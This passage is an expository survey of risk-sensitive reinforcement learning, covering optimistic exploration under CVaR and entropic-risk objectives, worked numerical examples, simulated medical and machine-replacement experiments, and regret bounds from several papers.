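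Liang and Luo (2023) prove in *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* that the lowered function is also the most favourable distribution the inequality allows. Their proof covers any risk measure that never ranks a distribution lower after its outcomes improve, so the same shift would also work for a learner with an entropic objective.

The more familiar alternative is to calculate the CVaR from the data and add a bonus. For bandits, problems in which the learner repeatedly chooses among actions and no choice affects the next, *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020) gives the bonus of one such algorithm, U-UCB, as

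(U/α) √( C log t / (2n) )

where returns lie between 0 and U, C is a constant and t counts all choices so far. The bonus has to cover the worst case over all distributions in that range, and Liang and Luo show that a bound of this kind is never tighter than the shifted distribution.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose the gamble also pays 100 with probability 0.01, with that probability taken from the outcome of 2. After 100 tries, with c = 0.5, the shifted distribution still has a CVaR of 0.5, because the payoff of 100 is far above the worst outcomes. A bonus based on the same 0.05 margin is (0.05/0.2) × 104 = 26, which raises the estimate from −1 to 25. In 2019 Tamkin and colleagues observed that CVaR-UCB, a bandit algorithm built on the shifted distribution, did better than U-UCB by an order of magnitude, but they could prove only the same regret bound for both. Liang and Luo later proved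 a better bound for CVaR-UCB.

U-UCB does have one advantage, which is that its log t term slowly increases the bonus of a neglected action, so the learner eventually tries it again. CVaR-MDP has no such term, so it can permanently stop choosing the gamble after an early −4.

At c = 0.5, the inequality gives a δ above 1, so it provides no guarantee. For 95% confidence, c has to be about 1.36, and the learner would then play the gamble about 415 times before giving it up.

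### One step of learning

In a problem with many states, the learner has to combine the shift with the distributional Bellman update. Like C51, CVaR-MDP stores each return distribution as probabilities on a fixed set of atoms. After the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it proceeds as follows.

1. For each action available in s′, it adds up the atom probabilities to get the cumulative distribution and lowers that by c/√n, where n is the count for s′ and that action.
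2. It calculates the CVaR of each lowered distribution and selects the action a* with the highest.
3. It turns the lowered distribution of a* back into atom probabilities, multiplies each atom by γ, adds r, and divides the probability between the neighbouring atoms.
4. It adjusts the network so that the distribution predicted for s and a moves towards this target.
5. It takes a* as its next action.

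The target in step 3 already includes the optimism about s′, so the estimate for s becomes optimistic too. Over many updates, this optimism spreads to earlier states. A state can then have a higher estimate because something unfamiliar lies ten steps beyond it, which guides the learner toward the unfamiliar in a way that random actions do not.

With continuous states, a pseudo-count takes the place of n. Keramati and colleagues train a second network, a density model, to estimate how probable each combination of state and action is in the learner's experience. Training this model once more on a familiar combination hardly changes its estimate, while an unfamiliar combination changes it a lot. The increase in the logarithm of the estimated probability is called the prediction gain, PG, and the pseudo-count after t steps is

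n̂ = 1 / ( exp(κ PG/√t) − 1 )

where κ is a tuning constant. A large gain gives a small count and hence a large shift.

The learner needs this count for every action before taking any. Training the density model on each action and then undoing the change would be slow, so CVaR-MDP approximates the gain as the model's learning rate times the squared gradient of the log probability. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased but found it worked well in practice.

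### What Proposition 1 and Theorem 2 cover

Both results concern policy evaluation, in which the policy is fixed and the learner only estimates its returns.

Proposition 1 shows that repeated updates with the optimistic shift converge to a single answer for any c. The distance between two return distributions is measured by the squared gap between their cumulative distribution functions, integrated over all returns. The shift lowers both functions by the same amount and cuts them off at zero, which cannot widen the gap at any point. The Bellman update for a fixed policy multiplies the distance by at most √γ, so the update and the shift together still shrink it.

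Theorem 2 gives conditions under which that answer is optimistic. Suppose the learner estimates a model from a fixed set of data from an environment with finitely many states and actions. If c is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the CVaR the learner calculates is at least the true CVaR for every state and action and at every level α.

In the conference paper, Keramati and colleagues set c to at least √((1 + 4S) ln(4/δ)) for S states, which grows with the square root of S. In the longer version, c grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and actions. The conference paper's proof bounds the total error in the estimated transition probabilities, which grows with the number of states. The longer version's proof bounds only the error in the cumulative function, at a finite set of points close enough together to bound the error between them.

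Even the improved constant is much larger than the values used in practice. For 25 states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the expression in the longer proof comes to about 8.7. Keramati and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 2 in an environment of that size. They chose 0.5 for their diabetes task and 0.8 for HIV, but the theorem does not apply to either task because both have continuous states. The theory therefore supports the form of the optimism but not the size of the constants they used.

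Neither result covers control, in which the learner changes its policy as it learns. Step 2 selects actions by CVaR, and no convergence result was known for that rule. Without one, Keramati and colleagues could not bound the regret or the number of episodes needed. Others have since proved regret bounds for CVaR, but for different algorithms. Keramati and colleagues also consider only policies that ignore past rewards, which may exclude the best policy.

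### Machines, HIV and diabetes

Keramati and colleagues tested CVaR-MDP in three simulations with α = 0.25, averaging results over ten runs. The main baseline is the same algorithm without the shift. It explores ε-greedily, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action it estimates to be best, and ε falls during training. They tuned both methods, trying about ten schedules for ε and four to seven values of c.

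The first task is a chain of 25 states representing a machine's age. Replacing the machine ends the episode at a cost that falls from about 23 in the first state to 10 in the last. Keeping it running costs almost nothing until the last state, where not replacing it has a mean cost of 8 but a wide spread. A learner that minimises the average cost therefore never replaces the machine. Under CVaR, the right policy is to replace it in the last state, because the worst quarter of the costs of not replacing it there averages at least 12, compared with 10 for replacing it.

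To compare those last two options, the learner must choose "don't replace" 24 times in a row. A learner choosing at random would do this about once in 17 million episodes. CVaR-MDP quickly reached the best possible CVaR, well ahead of the ε-greedy learner, and it also had an advantage at α = 0.1 and 0.5. Keramati and colleagues also tried an actor-critic method by Chow and Ghavamzadeh that maximises the mean subject to a limit on CVaR. They could not get it to perform well even on this task, the simplest of the three, and did not show its results for the other two.

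In the HIV task, six numbers describe the patient's condition, and every 20 days the learner prescribes one of two types of drug, both or neither. An episode has 50 decisions. The original simulator is deterministic, so every risk measure would rank policies the same way. Keramati and colleagues therefore added noise to the drugs' effectiveness. They compared CVaR-MDP with the basic ε-greedy learner and, for this task, an implicit quantile network. CVaR-MDP learned faster than both.

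The diabetes task is the most informative of the three because Keramati and colleagues tuned the methods on one virtual patient and tested them on three others. The learner chooses one of six insulin doses five times in each ten-hour episode. The simulator alters the dose at random and can delay it by up to 15 minutes. Glucose below the target level reduces the reward twice as much as glucose the same amount above it. CVaR-MDP matched or beat the ε-greedy learner on all three test patients.

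### Fewer severe episodes during training

For the diabetes task, Keramati and colleagues also counted the training episodes in which a patient had severely low or high blood glucose.

| Virtual patient | ε-greedy | CVaR-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% ± 3.6 | 4.2% ± 2.3 |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% ± 0.3 | 1.4% ± 0.6 |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% ± 0.3 | 1.7% ± 0.6 |

These losses occurred during training, so they bear directly on how much harm exploration does. The reduction is between 39% and 63%, although for adult 4 the two ranges share an endpoint at 2.0%.

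The optimistic learner suffers fewer of the worst outcomes even though it discounts them. Keramati and colleagues attribute this to speed, since a learner that finds a safe policy sooner spends more of its training following it. The baseline probably matters too, because an ε-greedy learner keeps giving random doses, including ones it already knows to be bad. Under the schedule that worked best in this task, it would still choose at random about a third of the time after 500 episodes. An optimistic learner tries an unfamiliar dose only until it has enough evidence.

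The gamble shows both effects. A learner that has correctly settled on the sure 1 but chooses at random in a tenth of episodes will play the gamble once every 20 episodes on average. After 1,140 episodes it will have played about 57 times, as often as the optimistic learner ever does, and it will keep playing. But a learner that avoided the gamble after its first −4 would have lost less than either. The diabetes result therefore shows that optimism can lead to smaller losses than random exploration, but it doesn't show that optimism is safe.

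The shift shows why Keramati and colleagues limit the method to outcomes that are "undesirable but not catastrophic". It removes the probability of the worst outcomes first, and any outcome rarer than c/√n disappears from the estimate. With c = 0.5, a disaster that occurs once in a thousand tries has no effect on the optimistic CVaR until the learner has tried the action 250,000 times and experienced about 250 disasters. McCarthy and colleagues' ORAC combines optimism with an explicit limit on costs, which CVaR-MDP lacks.

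### Optimism about a quantile

In *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025) apply optimism to a learner that maximises a quantile of the return (its VaR). They prove a regret bound for problems with finitely many states (S) and actions (A) and episodes of H steps.

The UCB-QRL algorithm is optimistic about the environment's transition probabilities. After each episode, it estimates the probability of every next state and considers all models within a margin of these estimates, which shrinks as 1/√n. It then picks the policy and model that together give the highest quantile, and follows that policy for the next episode.

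Quantiles are harder to handle than CVaR because they can jump. The 0.1-quantile of the gamble is −4, but if the probability of the −4 falls from 0.1 to 0.099, the quantile becomes 2. To limit such jumps, Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues assume that every value that can occur at a step has a probability of at least κ. Then a small enough error in the model cannot move the quantile far. Such a κ always exists when there are finitely many states and the rewards are fixed, though it may be tiny.

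After T episodes the regret is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

(2/κ)^H × H √(SATH)

The average regret per episode therefore tends to zero, but the first factor can be very large. With κ = 0.1 and five steps, it is 20⁵, or 3.2 million. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so regret can never exceed H per episode. In this example, the bound improves on that trivial limit only after more than ten trillion episodes. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove the exponential growth.

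UCB-QRL also considers only models that satisfy the assumption about κ, which the learner would not normally know. The paper conjectures that without this restriction the regret could grow in proportion to T. It suggests starting with a guess for κ and lowering it if the learner does not improve. The paper reports no experiments and leaves to future work an efficient way to find the best policy and model together.

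### Tree search with a CVaR objective

*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses CVaR and optimism in Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries out sequences of actions in a simulator and builds a tree of what might follow from the current state. Bad outcomes during the search are simulated, so the search itself causes no real losses.

Standard tree search stores an average return for each action in the tree. The two algorithms of Trinh and colleagues store a distribution. CATSO uses a grid of atoms, while PATSO keeps the returns it has observed and merges the closest pair when memory runs out. To choose an action, both draw a distribution by Thompson sampling, calculate its CVaR, and add the bonus

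C N^(1/4) / √n

where N is the number of visits to the state, n the number of tries of the action, and C a constant. Unlike the shift in CVaR-MDP, this bonus grows for an action that the search neglects. At C = 1, an action tried four times has a bonus of 5 once the state has 10,000 visits. The search needs this because an action's value can change as the search learns more about what comes after it.

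Trinh and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated value of the starting state shrinks as 1/√n, where n is now the number of simulated episodes. This value is a nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at each step to the CVaR of the next step. It can be much more pessimistic than the CVaR of the total return. For two plays of the gamble at α = 0.1, the nested value is −4 − 4 = −8, while the CVaR of the total is −2.6, because the worst tenth of the totals consists mostly of cases with only one −4.

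They compared both algorithms with UCT, the standard form of tree search, and two variants of it on five small problems. The figures below are the average number of catastrophes, such as bankruptcy or a fall from a cliff, per 200 test episodes.

| Task | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure | 119.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Route planning | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Shortcut beside a cliff | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
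| Betting | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded maze | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

Both algorithms avoided most of the catastrophes, except that CATSO had no advantage in route planning. In the treasure task, this caution greatly reduces the mean reward. The CVaR planners choose a certain reward of 2 over a risky option that yields 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise, a mean of 194.

All the baselines maximise the mean, so they do not avoid a risky action if its average is high. Keramati and colleagues had rejected such comparisons as uninformative for this reason. Trinh and colleagues credit the improvement to the information their algorithms retain about bad outcomes, not to better exploration. They did not test a version without the bonus, so they did not measure how optimism affects exploration.

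## How many episodes a CVaR learner needs

Bad outcomes in a tree search waste only computing time, but a learner that acts in the real environment faces real consequences in every episode it needs. Keramati and colleagues could not bound that number of episodes for CVaR-MDP. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) proved an upper bound on the regret of a different optimistic learner and a lower bound that applies to every learner. In their setting every return lies between 0 and 1, and K is the number of episodes.

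### One choice per episode

They start with bandits, in which the learner picks one of A actions per episode. If α is below 1/2 and K isn't tiny, then for every algorithm there is some bandit problem on which its expected regret is at least

(1/(24e)) √( (A − 1)K/α )

The lower bound on regret is of order √(AK) for a learner that maximises the mean and √(AK/α) for a CVaR learner, so an α of 0.05 multiplies the bound by √20, or about 4.5. The CVaR learner's average regret per episode is of order √(A/(αK)), so reducing it to a given value takes 20 times as many episodes as for the mean learner.

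The proof uses two nearly identical actions. One pays 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise, so the worst fraction α of its outcomes are all 0s and its CVaR is 0. The other pays 0 with probability α − ε and 1 otherwise, so its CVaR is ε/α. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the actions pay 0 in 5% and 4% of episodes, and their CVaRs are 0 and 0.2. A small difference in how often a rare event occurs therefore makes a large difference in CVaR. The learner has to try the first action about 475 times before the standard error of its estimate of how often that action pays 0 falls to one percentage point, and about 24 of those tries pay 0.

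In general, detecting a CVaR difference of g takes on the order of 1/(αg²) tries. A fraction α of them, about 1/g² tries, land in the tail. At α = 0.01, detecting the same difference of 0.2 takes about 2,475 tries, and about 25 of them give a reward of 0. The learner needs roughly the same number of bad outcomes at any small α, but it takes more tries to see them when α is smaller.

Wang and colleagues' bandit algorithm, Bernstein-UCB, comes within a logarithmic factor of the floor. It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the best value of a trial threshold ν minus 1/α times the average shortfall below ν. For each action the algorithm estimates the average shortfall, subtracts a bonus from it, and calculates the CVaR from the result. Understating the shortfall overstates the CVaR, so this is optimism. After n tries the bonus is

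√(2αL/n) + L/n, where L = log(AK/δ)

and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The α under the square root is what makes the bound tight. The best threshold is the α-quantile, and returns fall strictly below it with probability at most α. The shortfall is therefore zero in all but a fraction α of episodes, and since it never exceeds 1, its variance is at most α. Bernstein's inequality takes advantage of a small variance, whereas Hoeffding's considers only the range. With two actions, 20,000 episodes and α = δ = 0.05, the Bernstein bonus after 10,000 tries raises the CVaR estimate by 0.26. A Hoeffding bonus would raise it by 0.52.

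The algorithm needs the L/n term when returns are discrete, even though the term looks negligible. Brown-UCB, an earlier algorithm by Tamkin and colleagues, has no such term, and Wang and colleagues point out that its estimates are reliably optimistic only for continuous returns.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of Bernstein-UCB is at most 4√(AK/α) L + 16AL²/α. This bound grows at the same rate as the lower bound, but its constants are large. Regret can never exceed K, so with two actions and α = δ = 0.05, the bound is uninformative until K reaches about 470,000.

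### Zero regret with 400 losses

Wang and colleagues' claim that low CVaR regret "guarantees safe exploration" is true only in a narrow sense because, as with the earlier gamble, regret measures the quality of the chosen policies and does not limit the losses that occur. In the example with 5% and 4%, a learner that takes the better action in all 10,000 episodes has zero regret and still receives 0 about 400 times. A learner that always takes the worse action has a regret of 2,000 and receives 0 about 500 times.

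The regret bound does limit how often the learner uses a clearly inferior policy. If regret is at most 100, there can be at most 500 episodes in which the learner uses an action whose CVaR is 0.2 below the best. But this limit loosens as α falls, because the bound grows with 1/√α. An optimistic learner also deliberately keeps trying an action that may be inferior. If each outcome of 0 were a crash, the learner would need about two dozen crashes to tell these two actions apart, however risk-averse the objective.

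### Why the best policy depends on past rewards

With more than one step, the learner must also search a larger class of policies. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, give a two-step example. The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the learner does. At the second step, a safe action yields 0.5, and a risky one yields 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise.

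| Second action | Total returns and their probabilities | CVaR, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Always risky | 0 (1/8), 1 (1/8), 1.5 (3/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 0.5 |
| Always safe | 0.5 (1/2), 1.5 (1/2) | 0.5 |
| Risky after 0, safe after 1 | 0 (1/8), 1.5 (7/8) | 0.75 |

The best policy takes the risky action after a 0 and the safe action after a 1. Playing safe after a 0 would fix the total at 0.5 in half of all episodes, more than enough to fill the worst quarter. The risky action raises the total to 1.5 in three quarters of those episodes. After a 1, the safe action already brings the total to 1.5, while the risky one could leave it at 1. The learner is in the same state at the second step in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the state cannot treat them differently.

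Bäuerle and Ott's running budget, which Muni and colleagues also used, solves the problem. The budget here starts at the threshold ν and falls by each reward received (Muni and colleagues track the same quantity with the opposite sign). For a fixed ν, the learner only has to minimise the average shortfall at the end. Because this is an ordinary average, Bellman's equation applies again once the state includes the budget.

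With ν = 1.5, a first reward of 1 leaves a budget of 0.5. The safe action earns exactly that, so it leaves no shortfall, while the risky action leaves an average shortfall of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A first reward of 0 leaves a budget of 1.5, and the average shortfall is 1 for the safe action and 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 for the risky one. The best policy therefore takes the safe action after a reward of 1 and the risky action after a reward of 0. Its average shortfall is 0.375/2 = 0.1875, so the formula gives 1.5 − 0.1875/0.25 = 0.75.

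The learner still has to find the right starting budget. The formula is concave in ν for a fixed policy, and easy to maximise, but it can have several peaks when the policy adapts to ν. In the example, the value rises to 0.5 at ν = 0.5, drops to 1/3 at ν = 2/3, and then climbs to 0.75 at ν = 1.5. A learner that started at a low ν and only moved uphill would stop at ν = 0.5, so the algorithms search the whole range.

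In tests on this example, an optimistic learner with a budget averaged a CVaR of 0.75 over ten runs. Neural-network policies trained with gradients also reached this value, but their training first levelled off for a while at a policy that ignored the first reward.

### Value iteration with a bonus

CVaR-UCBVI, the many-step algorithm of Wang and colleagues, is for problems with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a fixed starting state. The learner knows the reward distributions but not the transition probabilities. Before each episode, it does the following:

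1. It estimates the transition probabilities from all the transitions it has observed.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates the average shortfall for every combination of state, budget and action, subtracts a bonus, and replaces any negative result with zero. It selects the action with the lowest result.
3. It chooses the starting budget b that maximises b minus 1/α times the estimated shortfall from the starting state.
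4. It plays one episode with this policy, subtracting each reward from the budget as it goes.

The simplest bonus is √(L/n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state and L is again a logarithm. The bonus does not depend on the budget, because the learner knows exactly how a reward changes the budget and doesn't need to explore to find out.

The first regret bound for CVaR came a year earlier, in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Ma and colleagues, 2022). The bound applies to any objective that is a weighted average of the return's quantiles, provided that the weight on any quantile is bounded. For CVaR, the weight is at most 1/α. VaR puts all its weight on one quantile, so the theorem does not cover it. The learner is optimistic because it adds an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. It lowers the estimated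 probability of every real next state by a margin for error and assigns the probability it removed to the imaginary state. Unlike CVaR-UCBVI, it also learns the reward distributions, which it shifts upwards in the same way as CVaR-MDP shifts returns.

The table below gives the leading terms for returns between 0 and 1, without constants and logarithms. The last column compares them at S = H = 25 and α = 0.05.

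| Result | Leading term | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | (1/α) √(S³AHK) | 559 |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Hoeffding bonus | (1/α) √(SAHK) | 22 |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus | (1/α) √(SAK) | 4.5 |
| The same, if returns have a density | √(SAK/α) | 1 |
| Floor for any algorithm | √(SAK/α) | 1 |

The lower bound comes from a tree of states in which only the last step gives a reward. Choosing a path through the tree amounts to choosing one action in a very large bandit, so the bandit result applies here too. The construction requires α below 1/2 and a number of states that grows exponentially with H.

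The Hoeffding bonus allows for a worst-case error at each of the H steps. The Bernstein bonus depends on the estimated variance of the next step's shortfall. Over an episode, these variances add up to the variance of the final shortfall, which is at most 1, and this removes the factor √H. Removing another √(1/α) requires the variance to be of order α, as it is in the bandit. Wang and colleagues could prove this only when the starting budget is close to the true α-quantile of the return, and quantiles can be impossible to estimate reliably, no matter how many samples the learner collects. For example, if the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its median is 0 by the usual definition, but the median of an odd number of samples is 1 half the time.

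They therefore assumed that under every policy and starting budget the return has a continuous distribution, with a density above some fixed minimum. This rules out the two-step example, the maze with its many returns of exactly −32, and any other problem with finitely many possible returns. It also rules out the tree problems used to prove the lower bound, so strictly speaking the matching upper and lower bounds apply to different problems.

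### Removing the density assumption

*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) proves the better bound for the same algorithm without this assumption. Rewards are never negative, so a starting budget of 0 leaves no shortfall, and the quantity maximised in step 3 is 0. The budget b that the learner chooses must do at least as well by its estimates, so b minus 1/α times the estimated shortfall is at least 0. The estimated shortfall is therefore at most αb, and so at most α. The true average shortfall exceeds the estimate by at most the estimation error, which shrinks with data. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance can't be larger than its average. The variance is therefore of order α plus a shrinking error, and the learner never has to locate a quantile.

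The price is in the smaller terms of the bound, which still carry the full factor 1/α:

(SAHK^(1/4) + S²AH)/α

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term outweighs the other terms in the bound only once K exceeds both S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α. Even for the small machine-replacement chain, with 25 states, two actions and 25 steps, the first condition requires about 390 billion episodes at α = 0.05. The bound holds for smaller K, but its improved dependence on α doesn't yet show. Chen acknowledges that the result does not establish optimality for every combination of α and K. The learner must still know the reward distributions.

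A computer cannot run step 2 for a continuum of budgets, so in practice CVaR-UCBVI rounds rewards up to multiples of a spacing η, which adds at most KHη/α to the regret. Wang and colleagues suggest η = 1/√K and treat the addition as minor, but this spacing makes the bound on it H√K/α, which grows with K as fast as the leading term and brings back the factor 1/α. A spacing of 1/K reduces the bound to H/α, but the running time then grows with K³ instead of K².

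### Using an ordinary optimistic learner

CVaR-UCBVI adapts one particular algorithm for maximising the mean. Wang, Liang and colleagues show that almost any optimistic algorithm will do, and for more objectives than CVaR. They consider optimised certainty equivalents, which have the form

max over b of { b + E[u(R − b)] }

for some utility function u. CVaR corresponds to u(x) = min(x/α, 0), an exponential u gives entropic risk, and a quadratic one gives a mean-variance objective. An ordinary learner runs on the problem whose state includes the budget and receives u as its only reward, at the end of the episode. Before each episode it reports an optimistic value for every starting budget, and the algorithm picks the budget for which b plus that value is highest.

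Because the reported values are optimistic, the highest sum is at least the best achievable value of the objective. The policy the learner then follows is worth at least b plus the policy's true value from that budget. The regret in one episode is therefore at most the reported value minus the true value, and the ordinary learner's regret bound limits this difference. For CVaR, the rewards can be as large as 1/α, so the total regret is at most 1/α times the ordinary learner's regret on its usual scale, plus an allowance if its values are only approximately optimistic.

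This extends the theory beyond problems with a small number of states. One of their results covers observations that include details the learner's actions do not affect, such as a changing background. The regret depends on the number of states the learner can influence, regardless of the size of the rest. That result requires returns to take finitely many values, and its algorithm, GOLF, is too slow to run on large problems. The general factor of 1/α is also larger than the one in the lower bound. A sharper version for CVaR also needed the density assumption until Chen removed it there too.

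Optimizing entropic risk doesn't require the budget. In the two-step example, policies that ignored the first reward were optimal for entropic risk at both levels tested.

### Exploring before the rewards are known

A learner can sometimes explore an environment before anyone has chosen what to reward. In *Risk-Sensitive Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Ni, Liu and Lai (2024) study how much data it must collect to later plan a policy within ε of the best CVaR for any reward function. They assume rewards of at most 1 per step, so returns are at most H. For each action, their learner maintains an upper bound on its prediction error, including errors at later steps, and it always takes the action with the highest bound. It stops exploring when the bound at the starting state falls to εα/3.

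They prove that this takes at most on the order of S²AH⁴/(ε²α²) episodes, and that every algorithm needs at least S²AH²/(ε²α) on some problem. The proof of the lower bound shows where the 1/α comes from. It adds a new first step to an ordinary problem. With probability α the episode enters the original problem, and otherwise it goes to a state that gives the maximum reward until the end. The worst fraction α of episodes are then the ones that entered, so the CVaR of the new problem is the mean of the original one. At α = 0.05, 19 out of 20 episodes on average give the learner no information about the original problem.

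Data collected for one α also work for any larger α, because the smaller α has a stricter stopping rule. In a test on a 21-by-21 grid, Ni and colleagues collected 30,000 transitions, equivalent to 1,500 episodes of 20 steps. At α = 0.05, the CVaR was 4.258 using the collected data and 4.308 using the true probabilities. With ε = 0.1, their upper bound is about 5 × 10¹⁵ episodes even without its constant factors, so it is a very poor guide to how much data a small grid like this needs.

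Risk aversion affects this exploration only through the stopping rule. A smaller α makes the learner explore for longer but does not steer it away from harmful states, because the learner cannot recognise them without rewards.

### CVaR applied afresh at each step

Everything so far concerns static CVaR, the CVaR of the total return. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) uses iterated CVaR, the nested measure from Trinh and colleagues' tree search. It defines the value of an action as its reward plus the CVaR, over the possible next states, of the value from there on. This definition is already a Bellman equation, so the learner needs no budget.

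Iterated and static CVaR can favor different actions. In the two-step example, the worst quarter of the risky action's outcomes are all 0, so a learner using iterated CVaR takes the safe 0.5 whatever happened before, and its static CVaR is 0.5 instead of 0.75. Du and colleagues recommend iterated CVaR when a catastrophe at any stage is unacceptable. Their example is an unmanned helicopter that must not crash, even though its controls may fail at any moment. Static CVaR suits cases such as finance, where gains in one period can offset losses in another.

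This caution can require far more data. The objective depends on the worst fraction α of outcomes at the first transition, then on the worst α of what follows those, and so on. A path that stays in the tail at all H − 1 transitions may occur in only a fraction α^(H−1) of episodes, which is one in 160,000 when α = 0.05 and H = 5. The regret bound therefore contains the factor 1/√(α^(H−1)), which is 400 in this example, or 1/√p if that is smaller, where p is the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy reaches any state. Du and colleagues prove that such a factor is unavoidable in some problems.

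As α goes to 0, only the worst possible return counts, so the learner needs to know which next states can occur, but not how often. Du and colleagues' algorithm for this case, MaxWP, values each action by the worst next state it has seen so far. Seeing a new state can only lower this value, so the estimates are never too low, and the algorithm explores without a bonus. Abandoning an action after one terrible outcome can be a permanent mistake under CVaR, but here it is correct if another action has a better worst case. The total regret stays below a limit that does not depend on K, though this limit can be very high because an outcome with a probability of one in a million takes about a million tries to discover.

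## How many episodes an entropic-risk learner needs

An entropic-risk learner can do without a running budget because its objective turns sums of rewards into products. Suppose an episode has paid x so far and will pay R′ from now on. Then

exp(β(x + R′)) = exp(βx) × exp(βR′)

and the factor exp(βx) is the same for every action still available, so it cannot change which action is best.

### The exponential Bellman equation

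Let W(s,a) be the average of exp(βR), where R is the undiscounted sum of rewards from the current step to the end of the episode. If taking a in s always gives the reward r, its exponential comes out of the average, and

W(s,a) = exp(βr) × E[W(S′)]

where W(S′) belongs to the best action in the next state, and W is 1 once the episode is over. This is the exponential Bellman equation. It multiplies by the exponentiated reward where the ordinary equation adds the reward, and a learner can solve it backwards from the last step in the same way. If β is positive, the best action has the highest W. If β is negative, the best action has the lowest, because higher returns make exp(βR) smaller. Taking (1/β) log W converts the result back into units of reward.

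In the two-step example, the second action is either safe, with a reward of 0.5, or risky, with a reward of 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. At β = −1, W is e^(−0.5) = 0.61 for the safe action and 0.75 × e^(−1.5) + 0.25 = 0.42 for the risky one, so the learner chooses the risky action, which has the lower W. Including a first reward of 1 multiplies both values by e^(−1), giving 0.22 and 0.15, so the choice stays the same. With β below about −2.7, the learner chooses the safe action whatever the first reward was.

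Liang and Luo connect this with the tower property, which means that applying entropic risk step by step gives the same number as applying it once to the total return. Two plays of the original gamble at β = −1 are worth 2 × (−1.72) = −3.44 either way, whereas the nested CVaR of two plays was −8 and the ordinary CVaR was −2.6. Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, extend the step-by-step treatment to a family of objectives. They prove regret bounds for an optimistic form of value iteration, with the best possible dependence on the numbers of episodes and actions. Their recursive objective is the same as the ordinary one for entropic risk, but for CVaR it is the iterated version.

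### The first regret bounds

A problem that is easy to plan for can still be hard to learn. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first regret bounds for entropic risk when the transition probabilities are unknown. Each episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so the return is at most H.

Their algorithm RSVI estimates W for a state and action by averaging exp(β(r + V)) over all past visits, where V is the current estimate for the state that followed. It then adds a bonus if β is positive and subtracts one if β is negative. Both changes are optimistic, because a lower W means a higher value for an averse learner. After n visits the bonus is

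c |e^(βH) − 1| √(SL/n)

where c is a constant, S the number of states and L a logarithm. RSVI also clips the estimate so that its value never exceeds the highest possible return. A second algorithm, RSQ, updates its estimates after each visit and so does not have to store past data.

Fei and colleagues point out that the learner needs a larger bonus the more sensitive it is to risk, whether it is risk-averse or risk-seeking. With β = −0.5, H = 20, and c and SL set to 1, an action in the first step with a value of 10 has a W of e^(−5), or 0.0067, and a bonus of almost exactly 1/√n. The estimate therefore stays at its ceiling of 20 until the learner has tried the action about 22,000 times. For an action worth 15, this takes about 3.9 million tries. A risk-neutral learner would have a bonus of 20/√n in units of reward, and its estimate for the action worth 10 would fall to 20 after four tries.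 The risk-averse learner thus explores far more persistently than the neutral one, even though the policy it is looking for is risk-averse.

The regret bound for RSVI is, up to constants and logarithms,

λ(|β|H²) × √(H³S²AT), where λ(u) = (e^(3u) − 1)/u

and T = KH is the total number of steps in K episodes. As β approaches zero, λ approaches 3, which gives a standard risk-neutral bound. At |β| = 0.5 and H = 20, λ is about 2 × 10^258. Since regret can never exceed KH, the bound is uninformative for any number of episodes that a learner could complete.

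Fei and colleagues also claimed that, for large enough K and H, every algorithm has a regret of at least order

((e^(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|) × √(T log T)

on some problem, whatever the sign of β. For |β| = 0.5 and H = 20, the first factor is (e⁵ − 1)/0.5, or about 295. As β approaches zero it approaches H/2 = 10, so at these values sensitivity to risk multiplies the floor by about 30. This is not an effect of the units, because the logarithm in the objective keeps every value between 0 and H.

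### Rare episodes dominate the average

The proof uses a bandit with two actions. In the risk-averse version, each action gives a reward of H, except in rare failures, when it gives 0. The probability of failure is close to e^(−|β|H), which is about one in 22,000 when |β| = 0.5 and H = 20.

The successes then contribute almost 1 × e^(−10) to the average of exp(βR), and the failures contribute e^(−10) × 1, so about half of the average comes from one episode in 22,000. These failures lower the entropic value from 20 to 18.6, but they lower the mean by less than 0.001. If they were twice as likely, the entropic value would be 17.8.

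A learner can tell these two cases apart only by counting failures. In 220,000 tries it can expect about ten failures in one case and 20 in the other, which is usually enough. For a risk-seeking learner the example is reversed, so the action nearly always gives a reward of 0 and one time in 22,000 gives a reward of 20. This learner needs the same number of tries, but it has to see about ten rewards of 20, while the risk-averse learner has to incur about ten complete failures. The regret bounds do not reflect this difference in training losses.

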